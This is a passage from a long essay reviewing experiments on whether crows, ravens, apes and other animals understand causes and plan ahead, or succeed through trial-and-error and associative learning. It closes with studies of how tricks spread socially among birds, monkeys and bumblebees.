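Children succeed with the hidden U-tube. The University of Cambridge's *Aesop's Fable* reports that they find the right tube by trial and error about as easily as in the other tests, so their success does not show that they understand displacement either. Comparing children with birds is also difficult because birds usually get 15 to 20 trials and children three to five, according to *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition*.

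### How adding up the trials can mislead

The birds in the water tests usually had 20 trials, and a common way to score a bird was by whether it chose correctly more often than chance across all its trials. A bird that got five of its first ten trials right and all of its last ten would score 15 out of 20.

| Trials | Correct | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---:|---:|
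| First ten | 5 | 62% |
| Last ten | 10 | 0.1% |
| All twenty | 15 | 2.1% |

The bird got 15 out of 20 right, which is above chance, but it started by guessing and learned the answer during the test. A reader who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that it understood the task.

In *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding* (2017), Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind re-examined the results of individual trials. They are two of the three researchers behind the learning rule used to estimate how long animals need to learn a sequence. They found that most birds improved considerably over the trials. Crows and jays did well from the first trial with heavy and solid objects, which Ghirlanda and Lind attributed to preferences the birds already had. All the birds had learned to drop stones for food before the tests began, and a solid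 block or a sinking lump resembles a stone more than a wire frame or a piece of foam does.

Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, had already tested this possibility by reversing the crows' history, rewarding them for choosing floating or hollow objects before the water test. The crows did much worse at first, while children's existing preferences made no such difference. The crows' poorer performance is good evidence that past rewards had contributed to the earlier successes. Miller and colleagues pointed out that the crows might have some weak understanding of the task but be unable to resist an object they had recently been rewarded for choosing. The crows learned to choose the sinking objects within 30 trials.

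A bird can learn even within a single trial, because it may drop many objects before the trial ends. In the articles that Hennefield and colleagues analysed, a trial involved one to 17 drops, each of which either brought the food closer or didn't. They therefore analysed each drop separately. When choosing between water and sand, the 22 birds showed no clear preference at first and, if anything, leaned towards sand. The odds of choosing water then rose by about 4 per cent with each drop. By these estimates, a typical bird would choose water about 35 per cent of the time at first, 54 per cent after 20 drops and 85 per cent after 60.

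This slow improvement is hard to explain if the birds knew why stones raise water, because they should then have seen their mistake after dropping one stone in sand. Hennefield and colleagues also found that after choosing water, a bird had five-to-one odds of choosing it again, but after choosing sand, it was no more likely than chance to switch. They concluded that the birds learned from seeing the food rise but not from seeing it stay put. The repeated choices of water are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because such choices would cluster towards the end of the test, once a bird had learned, even if no single drop had much effect on the next choice.

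They also tested whether the birds improved from one water test to the next. A bird that understood displacement should have learned later versions faster, but they found no significant sign of this. When they left out the tests that most birds had failed, the odds of a correct choice were 1.43 times higher for each later test (uncertainty range 0.99 to 2.08), just short of significance. The data are too imprecise to show that earlier tests didn't help the birds in later ones, and they fit a fairly large benefit almost as well as none.

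Several crow researchers had anticipated these criticisms. In 2015, Sarah Jelbert, Alex Taylor and Russell Gray acknowledged that birds rarely succeeded from the first trial, and that the sight of rising food and a liking for certain objects might both contribute to their performance. But they argued that birds learned a rule faster when it made physical sense than when it was arbitrary, and that this difference needed explaining. In the 2011 experiment, some crows also picked up useless objects and discarded them before seeing whether they would raise the water. The sight of moving food can't have prompted those rejections, although a crow used to stones could have rejected a light object because it didn't feel like a stone.

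Ghirlanda and Lind thought better experiments could settle the question. Hennefield and colleagues doubted it, because supporters of causal understanding had never specified how quickly an animal that had it should learn. At least one improvement seems possible. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* reports that children still solved the water tests when they could not watch the food rise, and suggests trying the same method with animals. Crows' string pulling gives no reason to expect that they would succeed.

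### Tools behind a screen

Two experiments published in 2019 are better evidence that crows use more than trial and error. In the first, reported in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues gave crows problems in which the birds needed one tool to get another. Wooden screens separated the parts of each problem so that a crow could see only one at a time, which removed the running feedback that had guided the string pullers.

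In the "stick" version, meat lay on a platform that collapsed when a stone fell on it. The crow had a minute to look round the compartments, and then found a short stick. It had to use the stick to pull a stone out of a tube, ignore another tube that held a second stick, and carry the stone to the platform. In the "stone" version, the crow had to use a stone to release a long stick, and then use the stick to pull meat from a tube. To pass, a crow had to get 16 out of 20 trials right.

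Eleven crows began with the stick version. Four met the standard in their first 20 trials, and four more did so within 43. One crow, Saturn, got all 20 right. The crows did much worse on the stone version. None of the three that began with it met the standard in 40 trials, and only four of the 11 that began with sticks ever did.

Gruber and colleagues suggested that stones were harder to carry or to think about. A simpler possible reason for the difference is that the crows liked fetching stones. The stone was always the correct object to fetch in the stick version and always the wrong one in the stone version, so a crow with this preference would do very well in the first and badly in the second. It would still have to remember where the stone was, because the researchers moved it between trials, but it would not need to think ahead to the platform.

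The second experiment is more convincing because it mixed the stick and stone versions with a third kind of trial, in which the crow started with a stone and the meat was on the platform. In these trials, the crow should ignore both hidden sticks and go straight to the food. Neither a liking for stones nor a habit of always fetching a second tool would work in all three kinds of trial. Four of eight crows met the standard, two of them after only 25 and 26 trials, but Saturn, which had been perfect before, failed.

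To succeed here, a crow had to remember at least where the meat was and use that memory to choose its first move. Reacting only to what it could see would not be enough, but memory combined with learned value might explain its success. The crows had practised at length matching sticks to tubes and stones to platforms that they could not see, and made about 31 errors on average in the harder stage of that training. A crow that remembered meat on the platform might find a stone attractive because stones and platforms had led to food, and then find the stick attractive because it led to the stone. This would be chaining based on remembered situations. Gruber and colleagues called their results "conclusive evidence" of planning several moves ahead. The results are good evidence that some crows can keep an unseen goal in mind, but weaker evidence that they imagine each step in advance.

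### Judging weight from the wind

Jelbert, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements*, tested something the crows had not practised in the laboratory. They trained six crows to drop heavy objects into a tube for food and six to drop light ones. Then they hung two new objects, one heavy and one light, on strings in front of an electric fan. When the fan was on, only the light object blew about. A few hours later each crow saw the objects in front of the fan again and could then choose between them.

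The researchers counted which object the crow touched first, before it could feel the weight. When the fan had been on, the crows chose correctly in 35 of 48 tests, or 73 per cent. When it had been off, they chose correctly in 23 of 48, about what guessing would produce. In their very first test with the fan on, 11 of the 12 crows chose correctly. Guessing would produce a result at least that good only about three times in a thousand.

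This design avoids most of the problems in the water tests. The crows' first choices can't reflect learning during the test. Each type of object came in a heavy and a light version, so the crows couldn't tell its weight from its appearance. A general preference for moving objects can't explain the result either, because the crows trained on heavy objects chose the one that had stayed still.

Henley (2020) objected in *Do New Caledonian Crows Represent <weight>?* that the crows had plenty of relevant experience from outside the laboratory. Wild crows handle leaves, twigs and nuts every day and see which blow away. In the few training videos Henley watched, a crow named David moved the light object three times with the draught from his wings. Henley argued that a bird with such experience can learn that things that blow about are easy to lift, even if it has no general idea of weight as a cause.

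The objection has merit, but the learning it describes goes beyond trial and error in the task. On Henley's account, a crow had learned in the wild that things that blow about are easy to lift, had learned in the aviary that things that are easy (or hard) to lift bring food, and combined the two on its first attempt. Associative learning can produce such combinations. In sensory preconditioning, for example, an animal first learns that two signals go together and then that one of them predicts food or a shock. It then responds to the other signal too. Jelbert and colleagues acknowledged that the crows might judge only how easily something moves and might not, for example, expect a heavy object to sink.

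Temeroli, Jelbert and Lambert (2024), in *Do kea parrots infer the weight of objects from their movement*, gave a similar test to eight kea. With the fan on, the birds touched the correct object first in 24 of 48 tests, which is chance level. They then put the correct object in the box almost every time, so they knew the rule but used their beaks to find out the weight. They weren't penalised for touching the wrong object, and kea are keen to handle anything new, so the result may reflect how they explore more than what they can infer. The kea also had only one five-minute look at the objects before choosing, while the crows had three such sessions and a further look.

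Crows do not apply what they know about weight to every task. In *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016), crows first learned to get food by pushing a platform down with their beaks. When the researchers moved the platform out of reach, some crows began dropping objects onto it, which looks like insight, but they did not prefer heavy objects to ones too light to work. They seemed to have learned that an object must touch the platform, but not that it must be heavy enough to push the platform down.

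Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, found the same limit in an older experiment. Three of six crows learned to pull meat out of a horizontal tube without letting it drop into a trap. Those three also solved a version on a table that looked almost entirely different, so they had learned more than a response to one apparatus. But they failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base that would trap the meat. They had apparently learned to keep food away from holes without learning that food falls. Taylor, who had worked on most of these crow experiments, wrote that there was still no evidence that the birds reason about causes they can't observe, such as gravity and force. He thought it too early to conclude that they never do, because the same species had failed to plan with strings but had planned successfully with sticks and stones.

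## Ravens and apes that keep a tool for later

The crows that used tools behind wooden screens had to remember an unseen goal for only a short time. Keeping a tool for hours, or until the next morning, seems to take more foresight. Psychologists test for this foresight by offering an animal a choice of objects, including one that will be useful only later. Much of the dispute over whether animals plan concerns two such experiments, one with apes and one with ravens. Critics think the rewards the animals had already earned with the tools could explain both results.

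In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested bonobos and orangutans (five of each, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*). The apes first learned to get food out of an apparatus by pushing a tube into it. In the test, the researchers blocked the apparatus and laid out eight objects, two of them suitable tools. They then sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any objects it had left behind. An hour later they unblocked the apparatus and let the ape return. The ape could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

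The apes managed this more often than baseline, and did so again when the delay was 14 hours. They also succeeded with a second tool, a hook for reaching a bottle, when they could not see the apparatus while choosing. In a final experiment, Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out simple reward. New apes got food for bringing the hook back, without having to use it. If food alone made apes carry tools, these apes should have carried the hook too, but they brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier results were "a genuine case of future planning".

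The final experiment provides weaker evidence than it appears to. These apes had received only the basic training, while those in the earlier hook test had already earned food by saving the tube. Lind also noted that more time passed between picking up the hook and getting the food, which makes the connection harder to learn. Two of the four apes never tried to solve the problem.

Mulcahy (2018) acknowledged another reason for doubt in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*. None of the apes in the early studies did anything to protect a tool they would supposedly need, and they often lost it. He then tested an orangutan that did hang its tool up. This looks more like preparation, but reward could also strengthen a habit of hanging up tools, because an ape that still has its tool gets the food.

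### Ravens with a stone and a bottle cap

Birds had already shown some signs of planning, but mostly when hiding food. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub-jays hid food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast, though Canada jays did not. These birds hide food naturally, so they may have an inherited skill that works only for food stores.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, chose two tasks that ravens have no known tendency to perform. In one, a raven put a stone into a box to release food. In the other, it gave a person a bottle cap as a token in exchange for food. The five adult ravens had grown up with people, and four took part in each task. The ravens had five trials to learn what the stone did and 35 to learn to exchange the token. They could also learn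 that some other objects were useless.

Before the first test, each raven either saw the baited box without having a stone or met the person asking for a token without having one. An hour later, in a different place, the raven could choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person became available 15 minutes later. In this version of the token task, the ravens chose from three trays in a row and could save up to three tokens. In two later tests, the tray also held a piece of less attractive food, which the raven could eat at once if it gave up the useful object.

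| Test | Stone chosen | Stone used | Token chosen | Token exchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 | 43 | 143 of 144 | 111 |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 | 16 | 24 of 24 | 23 |
| 15-minute wait, food on tray | 31 of 42 | 30 | 41 of 56 | 37 |
| No wait, food on tray | 42 of 42 | 42 | 56 of 56 | 56 |

Guessing would have given 25 per cent correct in the first two tests and 20 per cent in the others. On her ninth trial, a raven named None found a way to open the box without the stone. She would probably have scored higher with the stone otherwise. The researchers left her out of the later stone tests.

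Kabadayi and Osvath argued that the ravens had planned, and that habit could not explain their first choices. The ravens had eight first trials between them across the two tasks, and they chose the useful object in all eight and went on to use it in six. They also turned down food they could have eaten immediately, which they always took when the tray held no stone or token. They chose the useful object more often when they did not have to wait. Kabadayi and Osvath reasoned that the delay should have made no difference if the ravens had simply come to like the object for itself.

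The first reactions were favourable. Jonathan Redshaw, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, told Scientific American that flexible planning may have evolved at least twice, in two very distant branches of the animal kingdom. But he soon co-wrote a critique with the crow researcher Alex Taylor, asking whether simpler explanations would do. Hampton (2019) wrote more bluntly in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the study "does not demonstrate planning in ravens".

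### The same choices without imagination

Lind tested the critics' suspicion by simulating animals that learned by the rule he had developed with Enquist and Ghirlanda. He gave them the training that the real animals had received. The simulated apes had at least 11 training trials with the tube and five with the hook. The simulated ravens had at least eight with the stone and 35 with the token. The ravens also had five unrewarded encounters with the useless objects, a number Lind had to assume because Kabadayi and Osvath did not report it.

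After this training, the program went through the tests in the order the animals had taken them. Successful choices still led to food, so the simulated animals kept learning. Lind ran 500 of them in each simulation and gave every action the same starting value, so no object had an advantage before training. He represented each minute of waiting as a step in which nothing happened. The waits had little effect because what an animal has learned about an object's value can last far longer than 17 hours.

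The value of the food spreads backwards through conditioned reinforcement, first to the sight of the person with an outstretched hand and then to the token that the raven gives them. The useless objects lose value each time the raven handles one and gets no food.

Lind's settings show how strong this effect can be. He gave the good food a value of 6 and every action a starting value of 1. Each experience closed a fifth of the gap between an action's estimated value and what the animal got. Ignoring a small penalty for each action, the value of taking the token would be close to 6 after 35 rewarded exchanges, and the value of taking a useless object would fall to about 0.33 after five unrewarded attempts. Faced with a token and three useless objects, the program would choose the token about 99 per cent of the time on its first test, without representing the future. The real ravens chose it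 in 143 of 144 cases.

The full simulation also reproduced several other patterns from the experiments. The apes did better over the first two experiments and worse when they switched to the hook. The ravens did better than the apes, which Lind attributed partly to their extra training and their experience with the useless objects. The ravens also chose the useful object less often when there was food on the tray and a wait, but almost always chose it when there was no wait. When Lind removed the rule's estimates of the value of situations and left only those for actions, the program could not learn to take the tool and increasingly took the small reward, so its earlier success had depended mostly on conditioned reinforcement.

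The simulations matched some results less well. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, perhaps because the real birds had long experience of people, objects and experiments. The simulated apes brought the hook back more often than the real apes did in Mulcahy and Call's final experiment. Lind pointed out that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would narrow the gap, but adjusting a model after seeing the result gives it only weak support.

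The mismatch over the small reward seems more important. With the token, the simulated ravens almost never took the food on the tray. The real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials when they had to wait 15 minutes for the better food. Lind acknowledged that the real ravens' performance dropped further than the model's. Real ravens may discount a delayed reward, an effect almost absent from this model. Discounting would not show that they plan, since many animals prefer food now to food later, but the mismatch suggests that the model leaves out something that affected their choices.

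### What the simulation leaves open

Lind concluded that associative learning could not be ruled out as a complete explanation of both experiments. His simulation does not establish that reward learning actually produced the animals' choices. He compared the model with about a dozen averages, and he chose the values of the food and the speed of learning himself because nobody had measured them. An animal that imagined its next meeting with the box would also choose the stone. The simulation is still a serious problem for the original argument, because Kabadayi and Osvath had inferred planning largely by ruling out simpler explanations.

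A correct first choice shows that a raven did not learn the answer during the test, but it had already learned during training that the stone or token led to food. The novelty of the tasks makes an inherited routine unlikely, which was the main worry about Betty the crow and her wire, but the researchers had taught the ravens both tasks. Osvath and Persson (2013) had recognised this kind of problem in *Great apes can defer exchange*. They found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save a token to exchange later, but conceded that the apes might have chosen it because of its long history of reward.

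Defenders of the raven study have relied more on its self-control trials. Alice Auersperg, a biologist who studies problem-solving in parrots, told Gizmodo that these trials counted against a simple association with food. They do count against the simplest kind, in which an action gains value only if food follows immediately. But if the raven has come to value the stone more than the small piece of food, it doesn't need self-control to choose the stone. Fish and crabs also learn to pass up small prey when larger prey are plentiful.

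The ravens' response to the delay is harder to interpret. They did better without a wait, as one would expect if they took the future into account. But the test without a wait was also their last, so they had had the most practice by then. They also walked past the box or the person on the way to the tray, and having just seen either could have made the useful object more attractive. Lind suggested that they also did better because every correct choice in this test could lead straight to food.

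Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Kabadayi's doctoral thesis, *Planning and inhibition in corvids* (2017), defined it by behaviour, as making a decision that affects what happens later in another place. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to critics, defined flexible planning as deciding about futures the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no inherited disposition. Lind accepted that his program planned in this sense, even though it could not imagine anything. If that is all planning means, the ravens planned, and so would a dog trained to put toys in a basket. Most people who hear that ravens plan for tomorrow probably take "plan" to mean more than this.

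### Two useful tools on the same tray

The critics mainly proposed improving the test by offering the animal several tools that had all brought food before. If only one will work on the problem ahead, the animal can't succeed by choosing the tool with the best history of reward. In a study of children, each child saw a particular problem and then chose between two objects that they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they could remember which problem they had seen. Children of this age might therefore pass the test given to the ravens without thinking ahead.

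Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tried this design with crows. The team included supporters and critics of earlier claims about animal planning, and registered its method in advance. The crows learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform and a hook to operate a dispenser. They then learned the order of events using only the tube. A crow looked at the baited tube for one minute, waited five minutes next door, chose one item from a tray, and got access to the tube ten minutes later. The tray held all three tools, a ball and a tiny piece of apple. In some training trials the tube held only apple and the tray offered meat, so the best choice was the meat.

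Of the nine crows that began training, three did not master the tools and two did not learn to choose the right tool for the tube. The other four went on to the test, in which they saw either the platform or the dispenser before choosing a tool. They had not encountered either apparatus in this sequence before. The stick had been the right tool throughout the tube training, so a crow choosing by reward history should have taken it every time.

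Three crows did much better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Neptune chose correctly in nine of ten trials, and Triton and Uranus each did so in seven. Saturn, which had a perfect score in one of the tests behind screens, chose correctly in only three. Because the crows might have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there had been only three options, and the same three crows still beat chance.

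A score of seven is less impressive if a crow remembered only that it had not seen the tube, rejected the stick, and guessed between the stone and the hook. A crow doing this would get seven or more right about 17 per cent of the time, but would reach Neptune's score only about 1 per cent of the time.

This is better evidence than the raven study because a tool's value alone can't explain why a crow took the stone after seeing the platform and the hook after seeing the dispenser. At least one crow, and probably more, must have remembered something about the apparatus for five minutes and used that memory to choose. But as with the tools behind screens, memory combined with learned value could explain the choice. Boeckle and colleagues accepted that they could not completely rule out some kind of associative learning.

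They suggested removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watched, as a further control. A crow that expected to use the stone later should take the apple instead. If the sight of the platform had simply made the stone more attractive, the crow might well take the stone anyway.

### Do animals remember what came first?

Lind has also made a broader argument that would cast doubt on planning even where no experiment has tested a simpler explanation. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, argue that animals are poor at remembering the order in which they perceived things. An animal that remembered events but not their order would have trouble with plans, which have an order, and with causal explanations, since a cause comes before its effect.

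In Lind and Jon-And's account, each sight or sound leaves a memory trace that fades within seconds or minutes. After a green light followed by a red one, the animal has a fresh trace of red and a fainter one of green. It can use the difference in strength to guess roughly at the order, but it has not stored the order itself. They cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments that fits this account.

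One example is an experiment in which zebra finches heard sequences of two sounds, A and B. The birds learned to ignore BBA, BAA, ABB and AAB, and to respond only when they heard ABA or BAB. They might have been following a rule that the first and last sounds must match, so the experimenters checked by playing them longer sequences. The finches mostly ignored ABBA and BAAB, which follow the rule, and responded more to ABAB and BABA, which break it. Fading memory explains this well, because the birds' memory of the most recent sounds is the strongest. ABBA ends in BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which they had learned to respond to.

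Lind and Jon-And think a limited memory for the order of stimuli may be useful because it leaves an animal fewer situations to learn about. An animal that can recognise ten stimuli has ten situations to learn about if it attends only to the present one. If it also attends to the order of the last three, it has 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Animals can still learn long sequences of actions by chaining, which does not require them to remember the order. The ravens in Lind's simulation needed no memory of the whole sequence.

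The argument makes it less likely that a raven mentally rehearses a series of future events, but it doesn't rule out simpler kinds of foresight. The crows in the test with several tools needed to remember *which* apparatus they had seen, and a single memory trace lasting five minutes might have been enough. More importantly, most of the evidence comes from lights and sounds in an order the experimenter chose arbitrarily. An animal might remember order better when it makes a physical difference.

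### A towel, a tube and a reward

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*. An experimenter put two things, one after the other, into an opaque tube standing on a box. If a balled-up paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube, and a reward dropped in afterwards stayed on top. If the reward went in first, it fell through into the box and was lost. Two towels or two rewards also left nothing to win in the tube. The participant then chose between the tube and a green box that always held a smaller reward.

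For some participants, the experimenter tipped the tube up to show what was in it. For the others, the experimenter opened a separate small box, which contained the reward only if the towel had come before the reward in the sequence. The sequence predicted the reward equally well in both versions, but the order physically explained the result only in the tipped-tube version.

| Participants | Correct when the order made causal sense | Correct when the link was arbitrary |
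|---|---:|---:|
| 77 adults | 81% | 69% |
| 239 children aged 3 to 11 | 78% | 52% |

The causal connection made no difference to three-year-olds, but it clearly helped most older children until age 11, when they did about as well without it. Ten-year-olds can plan and understand causes, so poor performance with an arbitrary sequence is a bad guide to either ability. However, the children had only 12 test trials, while bonobos in an earlier experiment with arbitrary colour sequences had failed to learn a similar distinction in 2,400.

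The evidence from chimpanzees is much thinner than implied by the paper's subtitle, which credits causal framing with helping both species. Seven of the 13 chimpanzees reached the test, five of them in the causal version. None passed within the planned limit of 300 trials, though a young chimpanzee called Masindi passed after 324 because the researchers continued past the limit. Neither chimpanzee in the arbitrary version completed the test, so Reindl and colleagues could not compare the two versions. The capuchin and squirrel monkeys never reached the test.

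Masindi learned far faster than the bonobos had, and Reindl and colleagues thought the causal connection might be the reason. But the bonobos were a different species and used a different apparatus, and Masindi had already practised with a transparent tube. Masindi could also have learned the winning sequence by trial and error, without understanding that the towel held the reward up. Masindi's success is a reason to doubt that apes' failures with coloured lights show that they are generally unable to learn about order. Researchers would need enough chimpanzees to finish both versions to find out whether causal connections help chimpanzees as they help people.

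## How a rewarded trick spreads: bees, birds, monkeys and chimpanzees

Experimenters taught the ravens and apes in these tests what a tool was good for by arranging for it to bring food. In the wild, an animal is more likely to learn a trick from another animal that has already found it. When a whole group uses the trick, every member can seem to have understood it, even if one animal found it by luck and the others followed. How much intelligence the followers needed depends on what they learned from the animal they watched.

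Suppose one ape cracks a nut with a stone while another watches. In social enhancement, the sight attracts the observer to the place or the stones, and it then learns to crack nuts by its own trial and error. In emulation, the observer learns what result is possible, here a broken shell, and reproduces it without necessarily copying the movements. In imitation, it copies the form of the action, such as the grip and the swing. Researchers once used "imitation" for all of these, but Heyes (2021) reports in *Imitation* that most now reserve the word for copying how parts of the body move relative to one another.

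An animal can copy another's action and then keep doing it because it brings a reward, which is called reinforced mimicry. The animal then needs copying only for its first success, which Thorndike's cats had to get by luck.

### Milk bottles and sweet potatoes

The most famous example of a trick that spread comes from British tits, which learned to open milk bottles and drink the cream. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* dates the habit to southern England in 1921, when milk stood on doorsteps in bottles with waxed cardboard caps and cream at the top. According to *Social Information Transmission in Animals*, the habit began independently in several places and spread widely once a local population had it. People naturally assumed that the birds were copying one another.

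Sherry and Galef (1984), in *Cultural transmission without imitation*, tested this assumption with chickadees, the North American relatives of tits. They found that a bird that had fed from an already opened container could go on to open sealed ones without seeing another bird do it. The Conversation's *Milk bottle-raiding birds pass on thieving ways to their flock* adds that chickadees quickly learned to pierce foil by themselves, and that watching a skilled bird did not make them learn faster.

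The open bottle helps in the same way as the half-stripped pine cones that young black rats stole from their mothers. The bird can start at the last step, drinking, and so comes to find bottles attractive. It will then peck at a closed one, as tits peck at things all day. On this account, one bird could pass the habit to another that it never met. The experiment shows only that the habit could have spread this way. In laboratory versions in Canada and Austria, some birds discovered the trick alone, some learned from open bottles and some learned from other birds, so all three probably happened on doorsteps too.

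The other famous tradition began on the Japanese island of Koshima in 1953, when a young macaque called Imo dipped a sweet potato in a stream and wiped off the sand. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports that within a decade the monkeys were dipping their potatoes in the sea between bites, possibly for the flavour, and that by the 1980s some were stealing washed potatoes and others had dug pools out of sight of the thieves.

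Bennett Galef, the co-author of the chickadee experiment, doubted that the monkeys had imitated Imo, because the habit spread slowly. Each new washer gave the others one more animal to copy, so imitation should have made the habit spread faster and faster, but Galef saw no sign of this. The slow, steady spread is closer to what one would expect if each monkey had to work out how to wash for itself.

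This argument assumes that any monkey that starts washing food can be a model for all the others. If young macaques watch only their mothers and a few playmates, the habit could spread slowly even through copying. The overall rate of spread is therefore weak evidence against copying unless somebody also recorded who watched whom.

De Waal and Bonnie (2009) point out that the macaques were still washing potatoes more than half a century later, when none of them had known Imo. By then the habit passed mostly from mother to offspring. De Waal and Bonnie suggest that an infant clinging to its mother may learn to connect potatoes with the sea by picking up the pieces she drops. Enhancement and reward could therefore sustain potato washing, even though it is a lasting tradition. According to Heyes, few biologists, if any, still think the monkeys copied the washing movements.

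### When copying is itself a rewarded habit

An animal might also learn to copy because it has been rewarded for copying. Miller and Dollard (1941), in *Social learning and imitation*, illustrated this with two small brothers. The older boy ran to meet their father when he came home, because the father brought sweets. Once, the younger boy happened to be running behind his brother and got a sweet too. After that he ran whenever his brother ran. He was responding to his brother's running and had not learned to tell when their father was coming.

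Miller and Dollard called this matched-dependent behaviour and trained rats to show it. A leader rat had learned which arm of a T-shaped maze held food, and a second rat could find out only by watching the leader. Rats that got food for going the same way learned to follow. Others got food for going the opposite way and learned to do that, which suggests that the following came from reward and not from a fixed tendency. Miller and Dollard used the word "copying" more strictly, for cases where the learner also noticed whether its act matched the model's. They thought that reward could teach this too.

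A recent model puts the simpler version of the idea into one line. Gildea, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *An associative account of collective learning*, use a standard rule for learning which cues predict food:

ΔV = β × (λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the link between a cue and food, β is the speed of learning, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. λ is 1 when food comes and 0 when it does not. The new feature is that another animal's choice counts as a cue. For example, if β is 0.2 and both cues start at zero, a rat that finds food after joining a companion at a square adds 0.2 to the strength of both the square and the companion's choice. The next time, the total is already 0.4, so each gains only 0.12. If this continues, each approaches 0.5. The companion's choice then attracts the rat even when the companion goes somewhere else.

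In the simulations, groups learned a simple choice between two options no faster than individuals did. They did better than individuals only after the researchers moved the food to the other option. In this model, following others helps most when a recent change has made an animal's own experience out of date.

These accounts explain why an animal would do what another is doing, but not how it could tell from seeing an unfamiliar movement which muscles to use. A rat in a maze doesn't face this problem, because it already knows how to run. The problem is greatest with facial expressions, because an imitator can see the model's face but not its own. Many researchers have concluded that imitation must require something sophisticated, such as self-consciousness, although Heyes complains that nobody has explained how this would work.

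Her own theory, associative sequence learning, explains copying by ordinary association alone. An animal that repeatedly sees a movement while making it comes to link the two, so that later the sight alone activates the movement. An animal with many such links can copy a new sequence, because seeing the parts in order activates the matching movements in the same order. People get this experience by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors, moving in time with others and, as babies, being imitated by adults.

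If this is right, animals that live closely with people should be especially good imitators. The convincing reports do include chimpanzees raised by people, pet dogs and tame parrots, as well as apes that trainers rewarded for matching a person's actions. Pigeons and quail have passed tests too, but many of the bird experiments showed only that the observer used the same part of its body as the model. Children copy sounds and hand gestures, which they can observe in themselves, before they copy facial expressions. Reports that newborns imitate faces are evidence against this explanation, since a newborn has had no time to form the links. If Heyes is right, imitation is much weaker evidence of intelligence than Thorndike and most of his successors assumed.

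### How to tell what an observer learned

In a two-action test, each of two groups of observers sees a model get the same result by a different method. Heyes gives the example of a baboon that lifts a stick either with its whole hand or with its fingertips. If observers tend to use the grip they saw, a new interest in sticks can't explain their choice of grip.

The methods must differ in the movement itself, though, and often they do not. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning and recombination* describes puzzle boxes that wild great tits near Oxford could open by sliding a door left or right. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) gave bumblebees a box that also opened in two ways, and the bees kept to the way they had seen even after discovering the other. This is good evidence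 of social learning, but the bees may have learned which part to push rather than how to push it.

In a ghost display, a hidden thread or magnet moves the object as if by itself, with no animal demonstrating the action. Observers that learn from this must have learned from the object's movement. If they fail, the result is harder to interpret, because a moving object may interest an animal less than another animal would.

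*Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* (Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues, 2014) compared a live model with a ghost display, in which magnets moved the tools or the food. The model was Figaro, a cockatoo that had invented a way of using and making tools. Some of the 12 other birds watched him, and the rest saw the ghost display. All three males that watched Figaro became competent tool users, but the three females that watched him did not. Two of the males went on to make tools. The successful males used different movements from Figaro's, so the researchers thought emulation more likely than imitation. However, the birds shown the ghost display also saw the tools or food move, and they did worse, which counts a little against emulation. Figaro may have mattered mainly because he got the others to pay attention.

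The remaining control is to give naive animals the materials without a demonstrator. If they find the solution anyway, animals that watched a demonstrator may also have found it without copying.

### Bumblebees that pull strings

Bumblebees, which can also learn to roll balls for food, have been given several of these tests. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) taught bees that blue artificial flowers held sugar water. They then put the flowers under a low transparent table, each attached to a string that stuck out at the edge. A bee could see the flower but had to pull the string to reach it.

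None of 291 untrained bees solved this in a first attempt of five minutes. Those the researchers described mostly tried to reach the flower through the top of the table. Two bees succeeded on a second attempt. They were unusually exploratory and moved the string by accident while reaching for the flower. They took about four minutes, compared with 22 seconds for experienced bees.

Training in steps worked much better. The researchers first covered half of the flower, then three-quarters, then all of it at the table's edge, and finally moved the flower 2 centimetres further under. Of 40 bees, 23 completed the last step, after an average of about five hours of training. This method is called shaping, and each step required only slightly more than the bee could already do.

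The researchers shut a bee in a small chamber with clear sides to see what it could learn by watching a trained bee pull strings ten times. Then they tested it alone.

| Bees | Test | Succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Untrained, second attempt | Straight string | 2 of 25 |
| Had watched a trained bee | Straight string | 15 of 25 |
| Had watched a ghost display | Straight string | 0 of 15 |
| Had watched a trained bee | String on a different side | 0 of 14 |
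| Had watched a trained bee | Coiled string | 0 of 27 |
| Had pulled more than 20 times | Coiled string | 3 of 8 |

Watching obviously helped, but the successful observers took three minutes on average, not much less than the two bees that had found the solution by accident. The observers seemed to know where to go but not what to do there.

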